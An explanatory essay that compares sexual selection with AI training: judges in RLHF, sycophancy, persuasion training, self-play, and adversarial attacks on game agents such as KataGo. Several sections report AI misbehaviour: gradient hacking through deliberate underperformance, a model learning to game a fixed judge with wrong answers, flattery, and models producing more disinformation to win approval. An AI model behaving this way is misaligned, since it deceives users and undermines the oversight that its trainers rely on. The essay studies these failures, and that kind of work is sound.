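In later experiments, he decided in advance which features would be attractive. When he made swimbots prefer mates that moved little, efficiency fell. This preference rewarded swimbots for moving less, though they had to move to find food. An arbitrary preference for large, moving parts did no measurable harm. The harm therefore depended on whether the attractive feature went together with efficient swimming.

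### Whether mate choice helps engineers

A design is at a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design would be better. A population can get stuck there if selection always favours the highest score. Todd and Miller suggest that mate choice could draw the population away, through worse designs, until it happens to come within reach of a better optimum. They describe the small brain of early human ancestors as a local optimum, in line with Miller's theory.

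In 1995, Miller and Todd claimed five benefits for mate choice. It could help a population escape local optima, measure fitness more accurately, magnify small differences in quality, produce displays that later turn out to be useful, and split a population into species that search in several places at once. They gave the example of jet engine design, where separate species might arrive at different efficient designs in a single run.

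The wandering populations show that mate choice can take a population away from a peak, but an engineer also needs to find a better design. The preferences do not guide the population towards one, so it can only be found by luck. The population may also leave the best design it finds, although an engineer can easily save a copy. Todd and Miller presented the benefits as hypotheses and invited other researchers to test them.

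Leitão and Machado tested mate choice on three kinds of problem. In each, the first parent won a tournament of five and then chose its partner from five random candidates. The standard method picked both parents by their scores. On two of the problems, they also tried giving the first parent a random partner. This control matters because mate choice weakens selection for high scores, and weaker selection may itself help a population avoid getting stuck.

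The first problem was to find formulas that matched six mathematical functions. Each individual carried two formulas, one as its solution and one as its ideal partner. Over 50 runs, mate choice gave a smaller average error than the standard method on five functions and more than twice the error on the sixth, an easy one. On four of those five functions, random partners also beat the standard method, giving 14 to 88 per cent of the improvement that mate choice gave. On some functions, therefore, much of the benefit came from relaxing selection, regardless of preferences.

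The second problem was to arrange between 41 and 80 atoms so that their energy was as low as possible. Mate choice found the best known arrangement more often than the standard method for 20 of the 40 cluster sizes and less often for 13, with seven ties. Only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The advantage was confined to clusters of 41 to 60 atoms, where mate choice succeeded in 211 of 600 runs and the standard method in 162. For 61 to 80 atoms, mate choice succeeded in 104 runs and the standard method in 116. Leitão and Machado give no results for random partners on this problem, so they cannot show whether the evolved preferences caused the gains.

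The third problem was to pack circles into the smallest possible square. The first parent's own evolved formula scored candidates by combining measurements of how tightly they packed various smaller numbers of circles. The table gives the average side length of the square over 30 runs, for circles with a radius of 1.

| Circles | Best possible | Standard method | Random partner | Mate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
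| 8 | 5.86 | 6.02 | 5.96 | 5.99 |
| 14 | 7.73 | 8.07 | 8.10 | 8.00 |
| 20 | 8.98 | 9.72 | 10.28 | 9.60 |
| 24 | 9.86 | 10.77 | 11.84 | 10.80 |

Mate choice beat the standard method for 18 of the 23 numbers of circles that Leitão and Machado tried, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of those 18. With 20 circles, random partners made the results much worse while mate choice improved them, so the preferences must have contained useful information. But the researchers had supplied that information by deciding what the individuals could measure. When preferences could only be weighted sums of the measurements, mate choice beat the standard method for just four numbers of circles.

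Leitão (2019), in *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice in Evolutionary Computation*, got similar results in a larger test, which compared two kinds of mate choice with the standard method on 52 mathematical functions. When individuals had an ideal partner, they did significantly better than the standard method on 14 functions and significantly worse on one. When they scored candidates with a formula, they did significantly better on 16 and significantly worse on none. At the 5 per cent level Leitão used, chance alone would produce only two or three significant differences for each kind of mate choice. On 33 functions, however, none of the three methods differed significantly from one another.

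These comparisons leave out the computing time spent judging candidates, which is the algorithm's equivalent of the cost of choice in animals. An engineer could instead spend that time running the standard method for more generations or restarting it from a different population. Mate choice can give better solutions to some problems in a given number of generations, but these tests do not show that it finds them in less computing time.

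### Attractive individuals with poor solutions

Leitão also found that, on the four functions he examined in detail, mothers and their chosen partners ranked candidates in increasingly similar ways. Often they carried exactly the same preference genes. The Fisher process depends on this association.

On average, mothers also came to prefer candidates that scored worse than the ones they rejected. The pattern was weak on one of the four functions, and in some runs mothers' preferences came to match the scores almost perfectly. The program did not reward mothers for liking bad solutions, but a preference could spread simply because other individuals shared it, whether or not it favoured good solutions.

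The population also began to specialise. Some individuals became parents by winning tournaments and others by being attractive, and fewer succeeded in both ways. The algorithm could still improve its solutions because the first parent always had to win a tournament. If attractiveness had decided both parents, nothing would have favoured better solutions, and the population could have wandered as it did in Miller and Todd's simulation, which had no score.

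## Learning agents that compete for a judge's approval

Leitão's algorithm still selected one parent of every new solution by its score. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often have no such score, because no formula can measure whether advice is good. Instead, they reward the model for answers approved by a judge, which may be a person, an audience or another model. The model can earn approval by giving better answers or ones that merely appeal to the judge.

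### How approval changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pre-training), then learns to imitate example answers (instruction tuning). Judges usually come in after that. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores or ranks them, and training makes answers like the winners more likely.

People are too slow to judge every answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to choose the better answer in a limited number of pairs, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores answers in people's place. Developers can also ask an ordinary language model, called an LLM judge, which of two answers is better.

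*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and k is how strongly the training favours answers with higher rewards. Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the model before training agrees in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects the user in the rest, and that agreeing earns 1 unit more reward than correcting. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 40 per cent if k is 1, and to 83 per cent if k is 3.

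When training pushes only weakly toward reward, any feature of the answers changes by about k times its covariance with reward, where k is the strength of the push. Similarly, an inherited trait's response to selection depends on how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. A model that never agreed with false beliefs before training would not start to do so, because training would have no such answers to amplify.

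### Answers as ornaments

Mate choice and training on approval have several parts in common.

| Mate choice | Training on approval |
|---|---|
| Ornament | Style of an answer, such as its length, layout or flattery |
| Chooser | Judge |
| Preference | What the judge scores highly |
| Survival | Independent checks, such as running a program to see if it works |
| Genetic covariance | Retraining the judge on answers that earlier judging favoured |

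The match in the last row is poor. In animals, mate choice alone is enough to link preference and ornament. A judge's preferences change only if someone retrains the judge, and developers decide what the judge learns from. Training with a fixed judge is closer to sensory exploitation, because the agents' answers come to fit a bias the judge already had.

A peahen that chooses badly may also leave fewer young, which gives selection a chance to correct the preference. There is no such penalty when a reward model gives high scores to flattery. Every animal must also survive to breed, whereas a developer can train a model without any independent check. However, developers can read the answers, notice a bias and correct it.

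### Runaway and gradient hacking

The AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd compared runaway sexual selection with gradient hacking, a different problem in training. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the network's error. In gradient hacking, a model with a goal of its own would deliberately influence those changes to protect the goal. The forum post *Gradient hacking* describes one way a model could do this, which is to perform worse whenever training began to alter its goal.

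In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, Kidd (2022) answers no, because no agent directs sexual selection. But he thinks runaway shows that a search that takes only small, locally useful steps can go wrong without an agent misleading it. A large tail is easy to see, while the ability to survive takes longer to see, so tail size becomes a convenient substitute for fitness. The preference for large tails then hides the advantages of smaller ones. Kidd also notes that gradient descent usually changes a single model rather than a breeding population, and that it may be less likely than evolution to get stuck.

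Kidd recommends making the pressure for the intended goal stronger than the pressure for the substitute. Lande's condition supports this, since stronger selection for survival makes a runaway harder to start. Kidd also assumes that the peacock's train is very dangerous to the bird, but the evidence for that is weak.

A reader commenting on the forum version, *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, could not see where the positive feedback came from. The reader argued that if most females favour a certain tail length, a female should want sons with tails of that length, or slightly shorter because long tails are a burden, so preferences should shift towards shorter tails. One reply suggested that selection might overshoot for a few generations before the harm showed. No reply mentioned Fisher's answer, genetic covariance. But Xu and colleagues found a runaway unlikely when females have a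 favourite tail length, which supports the reader's objection in that case.

### A toy model of style and taste

An invented example shows when retraining a judge could cause a runaway. Suppose answers are most useful at 200 words, but the judge likes answers of 300 words best. Let z be the number of surplus words in the average answer, and t the number of surplus words the judge likes best, which starts at 100. Each round of training changes the average by

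Δz = 0.1 × [(t − z) − cz].

The term t − z pulls answers towards the judge's taste. The term cz represents independent checks that penalise surplus words, and c is the strength of those checks relative to the judge's pull. If c is 1 and the judge never changes, answers grow from 200 to 250 words and then stop, which leaves them longer than is useful but without runaway growth.

Now suppose developers retrain the judge after every round, and its favourite length rises by m words for each word the average answer has gained. Each extra word then changes the total pull by m − 1 − c, so the answers run away if

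m > 1 + c.

The judge's taste must therefore move further than the answers did, and how much further depends on the checks. This condition has the same form as Lande and Arnold's condition for females with a favourite tail length, with m in place of B/G. The table shows the eventual length of answers that start at 200 words.

| Rise in favourite length per extra word (m) | No checks (c = 0) | Checks as strong as the judge (c = 1) |
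|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed judge) | 300 words | 250 words |
| 0.5 | 400 words | 267 words |
| 1 | Grows by 10 words a round | 300 words |
| 1.5 | Runaway | 400 words |
| 2.5 | Runaway | Runaway, with about 2,290 words after 50 rounds |

A judge that only gets used to the current answers has an m of about 1, so even weak checks prevent a runaway. A larger m is possible only if the judge overshoots. For example, after a few rounds in which slightly longer answers win, it might learn to rate much longer answers even higher.

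The result also depends on the judge preferring a particular length. If the judge gives more points for every extra word, the 1 disappears from the condition, and without checks answers keep getting longer even when the judge is fixed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a similar case in a model for Indian languages. The developers rewarded the model for keeping its written reasoning short. The reasoning shrank from an average of 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores for the answers improved.

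Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, considers a judge that favours one of two competing models, rather than a style of answer. If the judge is fair, both models learn to give aligned answers, which fit human intentions and values. This outcome becomes unstable if the disfavoured model wins less often with an aligned answer than with a misaligned one, which wins only when the judge makes a mistake. If the judge's error rate is 5 per cent, the disfavoured model would have to win fewer than one in twenty contests between two aligned answers, so only an extreme bias has this effect.

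### What judges reward

Measurements show that many real judges respond to style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. They collected human votes on 100 pairs for each feature and compared them with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

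The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time. They chose the version with lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people often liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

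The reward models may have learned these biases from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. A rule that helps slightly with ordinary answers can fail badly on exaggerated ones, much as an animal can respond more strongly to an exaggerated copy of a natural trigger than to the trigger itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples in which the exaggerated answer lost, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

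LLM judges can also hide differences in human taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models, which reason before they write, 55.2 per cent of the time, and individual readers differed considerably. The LLM judge preferred them 98.3 per cent of the time. It also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging.

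Judges do not all share the same biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one did not favour longer answers. A style that raises a model's score with one judge may therefore have little effect on another, so scoring the model with a different judge is a simple way to test whether it has learned something generally useful.

These biases also affect public leaderboards that rank models by a judge's choices. AlpacaEval, for example, has a version that corrects for length, but the bias towards long answers persists, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a bias towards certain formatting can lower the rank of models trained on plainer text.

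A ranking can also favour whichever model helped to make the test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 models by how well they judged conversations. GPT-5.5 came second when it had written the conversations, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them. With that change, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 models stayed in almost the same order.

### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models protected a user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48 per cent of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking. The paper also describes a study which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Training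 models on human approval is therefore an obvious possible cause of sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how such training could increase flattery. For each question in which a user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. As the number of answers to choose from increased, flattery became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others.

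Approval can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false beliefs by just enough to keep flattery from increasing, but they have not tested this correction in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model might learn to evade detection.

Most flattery may arise in training before any judge is involved. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The table gives the models' average on each of three tests.

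| Behaviour | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training, the stage that uses people's or models' choices between answers, increased flattery in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect, though it reduced one form of flattery. Approval may still have contributed to the flattery, because the example answers in instruction tuning may include some by earlier models that were trained on approval. Commercial models may also be trained more heavily on users' reactions than these three were.

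Independently checking a model's answers on one task does not necessarily limit its flattery on another. The last stage of training for OLMo 3, one of the models, was designed to reward answers that can be verified. During that stage, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 93.5 per cent.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Outside chatbots, a judge's approval can mean money or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real texts (product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles) for training and another 1,024 for testing.

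GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different life stories, each of whom compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that most characters chose. In another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. The models had instructions to be truthful, and GPT-4o then checked their messages for false or harmful content.

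El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3 per cent more sales" means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3 per cent of contests with the untrained model's. The increases in harmful content are relative, and the starting rates were often low. The sales and election figures combine results from different trained models, while the social media figures come from a single model. The table groups the results by model.

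| Task and model | Training method | Share of contests won | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Imitation | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
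| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The evidence on sales is weak. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged the same number of Llama's pitches before and after text feedback, about 26 out of 1,024. In the third run the number rose from about 18 to 28, which accounts for the whole 14 per cent increase. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 and the increase hardly varied between runs. But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

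The simulated audience in El and Zou's study could not check a claim. A real customer who reads that a watch case is made of silicone can look it up, or return the case if it turns out to be something else. In the toy model's terms, the audience was a fixed judge with no independent checks. The study also covered only one period of training, which is too short to show whether the distortion would stop.

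In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's 520 times, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same rate as in the simulation. The test did not show whether the false claims caused this preference, or whether people would have changed their minds after learning the truth.

The effects of competing for approval also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The trained models again won more contests, and populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches again increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

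### Judges that learn

Developers can retrain a judge when a model starts to exploit it. Retraining can restrain display or encourage it, depending on what the judge learns from.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared a fixed judge with one that kept learning. They trained small language models on maths problems, using a judge that saw the correct answer beside the model's own. The judge was right 89 per cent of the time on a separate test. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

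| Source of reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge that keeps learning | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed judge, Qwen's reward rose almost to the maximum while its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge scored highly. The learning judge avoided this because each update trained it to score a correct answer above a wrong one. A program picked the correct answers by comparing final answers, and about 96 per cent of those it accepted were right. Another copy of the language model wrote the wrong answers by adding errors to correct solutions.

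The learning judge's preferences therefore followed correctness rather than whatever the model was currently writing. Its accuracy on the separate test stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout, which suggests that learning helped by closing particular loopholes rather than improving its judgement in general. The learning judge beat the rule-based program by only about half a percentage point, so the program alone could provide most of the benefit in this experiment.

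Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a language model against a judge, a reward model retrained over four rounds on fresh choices between the language model's latest answers. A much larger reward model made these choices in place of people. The language model exploited the judge less in later rounds, especially when the judge learned from the choices of all rounds together, but some exploitation remained after the fourth. The larger model's preferences never changed, so the experiment shows that a judge can get closer to a fixed standard but does not test what happens when the standard changes.

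*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's tastes change as they see a generative model's outputs, and the generative model trains on the outputs they select. If it trains only on those outputs, one with an early advantage eventually takes over. If its training includes enough outside data, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. The takeover is more like an ornament reaching fixation in Kirkpatrick's model than like Lande's runaway, because one of the existing outputs spreads and nothing grows without limit.

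Some newer systems have little outside data. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains its judge on whether final answers are correct, and another that uses the model's most common answer when nobody has supplied the correct one. If that answer is wrong, the judge and the model can learn the same mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a model that adapt only to each other may settle on shared shortcuts.

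*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains a question-writer, a solver and a judge together, and labels the better answer in each pair itself. For one type of pair, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with only 21.1 per cent of these labels in the first round, and with fewer than half until after the third. But another type of pair gave more reliable labels early on, and the judge still improved on an independent test. A system can therefore tolerate many bad labels if it has another source of good ones.

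### When approval builds ability

Training on approval rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. Hong and colleagues showed on a small scale, using a fixed judge, that a model can do this. Their result does not show that gaming must outpace real improvement, and several other experiments found improvement.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), training on a judge's scores, without access to the correct answers, raised a model's accuracy on maths problems from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. The gain was largest on the hardest problems. A model rewarded using the answer key did equally well, while random rewards gave no improvement. However, the training lasted only 100 steps, and in one of Hong and colleagues' tests accuracy collapsed only at around step 120. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a longer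 run would better test whether the judge can withstand exploitation.

A check can be useful even if it covers only some answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. The model could raise its score by adding praise for its own prediction, so the developers based part of the reward on a program that compares the predictable parts of the model's answer with the real response. Self-praise does not raise that part of the reward.

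After training against a judge, the model for Indian languages improved in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and it produced fewer empty or unfinished answers. But it became worse at answering in the language the user had asked for. A simple program can identify the language of an answer, so developers could penalise this fault without a better judge.

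## Learning agents trained against one another

Developers don't need a judge if they train agents on a game whose rules decide the winner. An agent can't win such a game with flattery or longer answers. But winning depends on the opponent, so two agents can escalate like the males in the weapons game, with neither gaining on the other. An agent can also win with a trick that works only on the opponents it trained with.

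### How opponents set the task

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent faces opponents of similar skill throughout training, and nobody has to design a series of harder tasks.

An agent that trains only against its latest copy may learn to beat that copy and forget how to beat earlier ones, so developers often keep a pool of opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to use such a pool. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against a mixture of its opponents' past strategies, but it learns little from many of these games because the opponent is far too weak or too strong. A prioritised version picks the more challenging opponents more often. Zong and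 colleagues describe how AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also had opponents whose only purpose was to find the main agents' weaknesses.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) showed that a simple contest can produce many skills. They placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if any was visible, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so.

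| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes too | Later still |

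Agents could ride on boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and any box they were holding moved with them. Some hiders also escaped from the play area behind boxes, and other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Agents won games with these tricks, which would be useless outside the simulator.

Building shelters looks more useful, so Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents first rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents first rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.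 On the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and ended up no better, even though hiders had built shelters in millions of games.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were so entangled with the rest of the network that the agents could not easily reuse them. Most of the comparisons used only three training runs, so the small differences are uncertain. But the comparisons show that an impressive skill in one contest can be of little help in a closely related task.

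### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat the earlier ones. This is true if players differ only in overall strength. If strength works like a chess rating and each new version beats the previous one in 70 per cent of games, the odds multiply, so after three rounds the newest version should beat the original in about 93 per cent of games.

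In rock-paper-scissors, an agent could switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the last only ties with the first. Wins over recent opponents can therefore look like progress when the agent is only cycling through the same strategies.

In most games, some strategies are stronger than others overall, but some also beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game's strategies as a spinning top whose height is strength and whose width is the number of cycles. The top narrows towards its upper end, so the best strategies should form few cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human chess games by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy.

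An agent can get worse at a game while its win rate against its training partner stays steady. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents against each other in a game of claiming squares on a grid. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6 per cent of them, although it still won about half of its games against its training partner. Each agent had adapted to the other's habits.

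When Singh replaced the partner with the random player in a fifth of the training games, the final win rate against the random player averaged 77.1 per cent over ten runs. This remedy is less convincing because the agent had already faced the random player in training. The collapse appeared in a single run, so it is unclear how common such collapses are.

### Winning by confusing the opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, deliberately trained agents to exploit a particular opponent. They used simulated humanoid robots that had learned several games through self-play. In one game, a runner has to reach a line and a blocker has to stop it. The researchers froze the runner, so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new blocker against it with less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had received.

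The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent, so the runner was not losing simply because the blocker looked unusual.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the contorted blocker, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Seeing the blocker therefore helped the runner in normal games but made it vulnerable to the contorted posture, much as a display can exploit an animal's senses.

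Training the runner further against the contorted blocker cut the blocker's wins from 87 to about 10 per cent. The researchers then trained another blocker against the improved runner. This one won at least as often as the first originally had, but did so by tripping the runner up.

These robots played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that had learned Go through self-play and was far better than any human. Training their adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

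The adversary steered the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost such a group. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so a cycle can include even a player among the strongest.

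KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attacks against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table shows how often a defended program lost when it searched about 65,000 positions per move.

| Defence | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
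|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had been trained on, and all three made new attacks take more computing power to find. But the successful attack on the second defence took only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent whose only opponent evaluates positions exactly as it does may never explore the positions that both misjudge.

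### Escalation in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making its rivals crash and outlasting them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to write and modify warriors, while an evolutionary algorithm kept the most successful warriors of several different types.

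They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, these specialists could beat or tie with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but a single specialist did so against only 27.9 per cent on average, so most were adapted mainly to the one opponent they had evolved against.

The researchers then evolved a new warrior in each round to defeat the winners of previous rounds, and repeated the process from 96 starting points. They tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones. On average, the share that a warrior could beat or tie with rose over the rounds, and one of the warriors they highlight beat 80 per cent. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

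Warriors became more general even when each new one faced only the winner of the previous round. When each new warrior instead faced up to ten past winners, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77 per cent. But in both cases the search in each round started from all the earlier winners, so even the first method retained some information from past contests.

The study shows that escalation can produce warriors that do well against a range of opponents, but not that it produces generally useful abilities. The warriors can only play Core War, and the language model that wrote them did not learn from their battles.

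### Language models that play games

Researchers can test whether language models learn anything more general from games by giving the models problems from other fields. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on three games: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and their reward depended only on the result of the game.

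Self-play raised the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training the model instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7 per cent. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained 2 points from self-play.

Training on poker alone raised the Qwen model's score to 43.4 per cent. Such a simple game can hardly have taught it much mathematics or science, so the model probably learned to make better use of knowledge it already had, for example by working through cases one at a time.

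In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more games and checked each by having a second model program it independently from the same rules. They first trained models to imitate a larger model playing against itself, then let those models learn through self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
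|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4, 9 billion parameters | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the reasoning in the examples rather than the moves. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the smaller Qwen model's score fell to 28.8 per cent, well below its starting score. Games were not essential either. The same amount of training on ordinary reasoning problems brought this model to 60.8 per cent, and it helped Mistral Nemo more than the games did.

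Self-play could even undo some of the benefit. When models were trained on the new games with Liu and colleagues' older method, their scores usually peaked within the first 40 steps and then were well below their starting point for most of the training. Liu and colleagues had seen a more extreme failure when they didn't correct for the advantage of playing a particular role, such as moving first. Models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps, and their skills no longer transferred.

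Even within the same game, better play may not carry over to new opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models as hiders and seekers against six types of opponent. Training improved their play against familiar opponents, but its benefit against unfamiliar ones depended on the role and the opponent.

### Testing for general skill

The most obvious test is to play the agent against opponents it never met in training. Zong and colleagues also recommend matches between new and old versions, which would expose cycling. But ordinary opponents can miss a rare weakness. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness that Wang and colleagues found.

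A stricter test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. In a fair game where players swap sides, a perfect player would win at least half of its games against anyone. KataGo won fewer than 3 per cent against the adversary, so it fell short by more than 47 percentage points. The true shortfall could be larger, since a better adversary might exist.

An agent that beats unfamiliar opponents may still lack general skill, because different opponents can share a weakness. The Go adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

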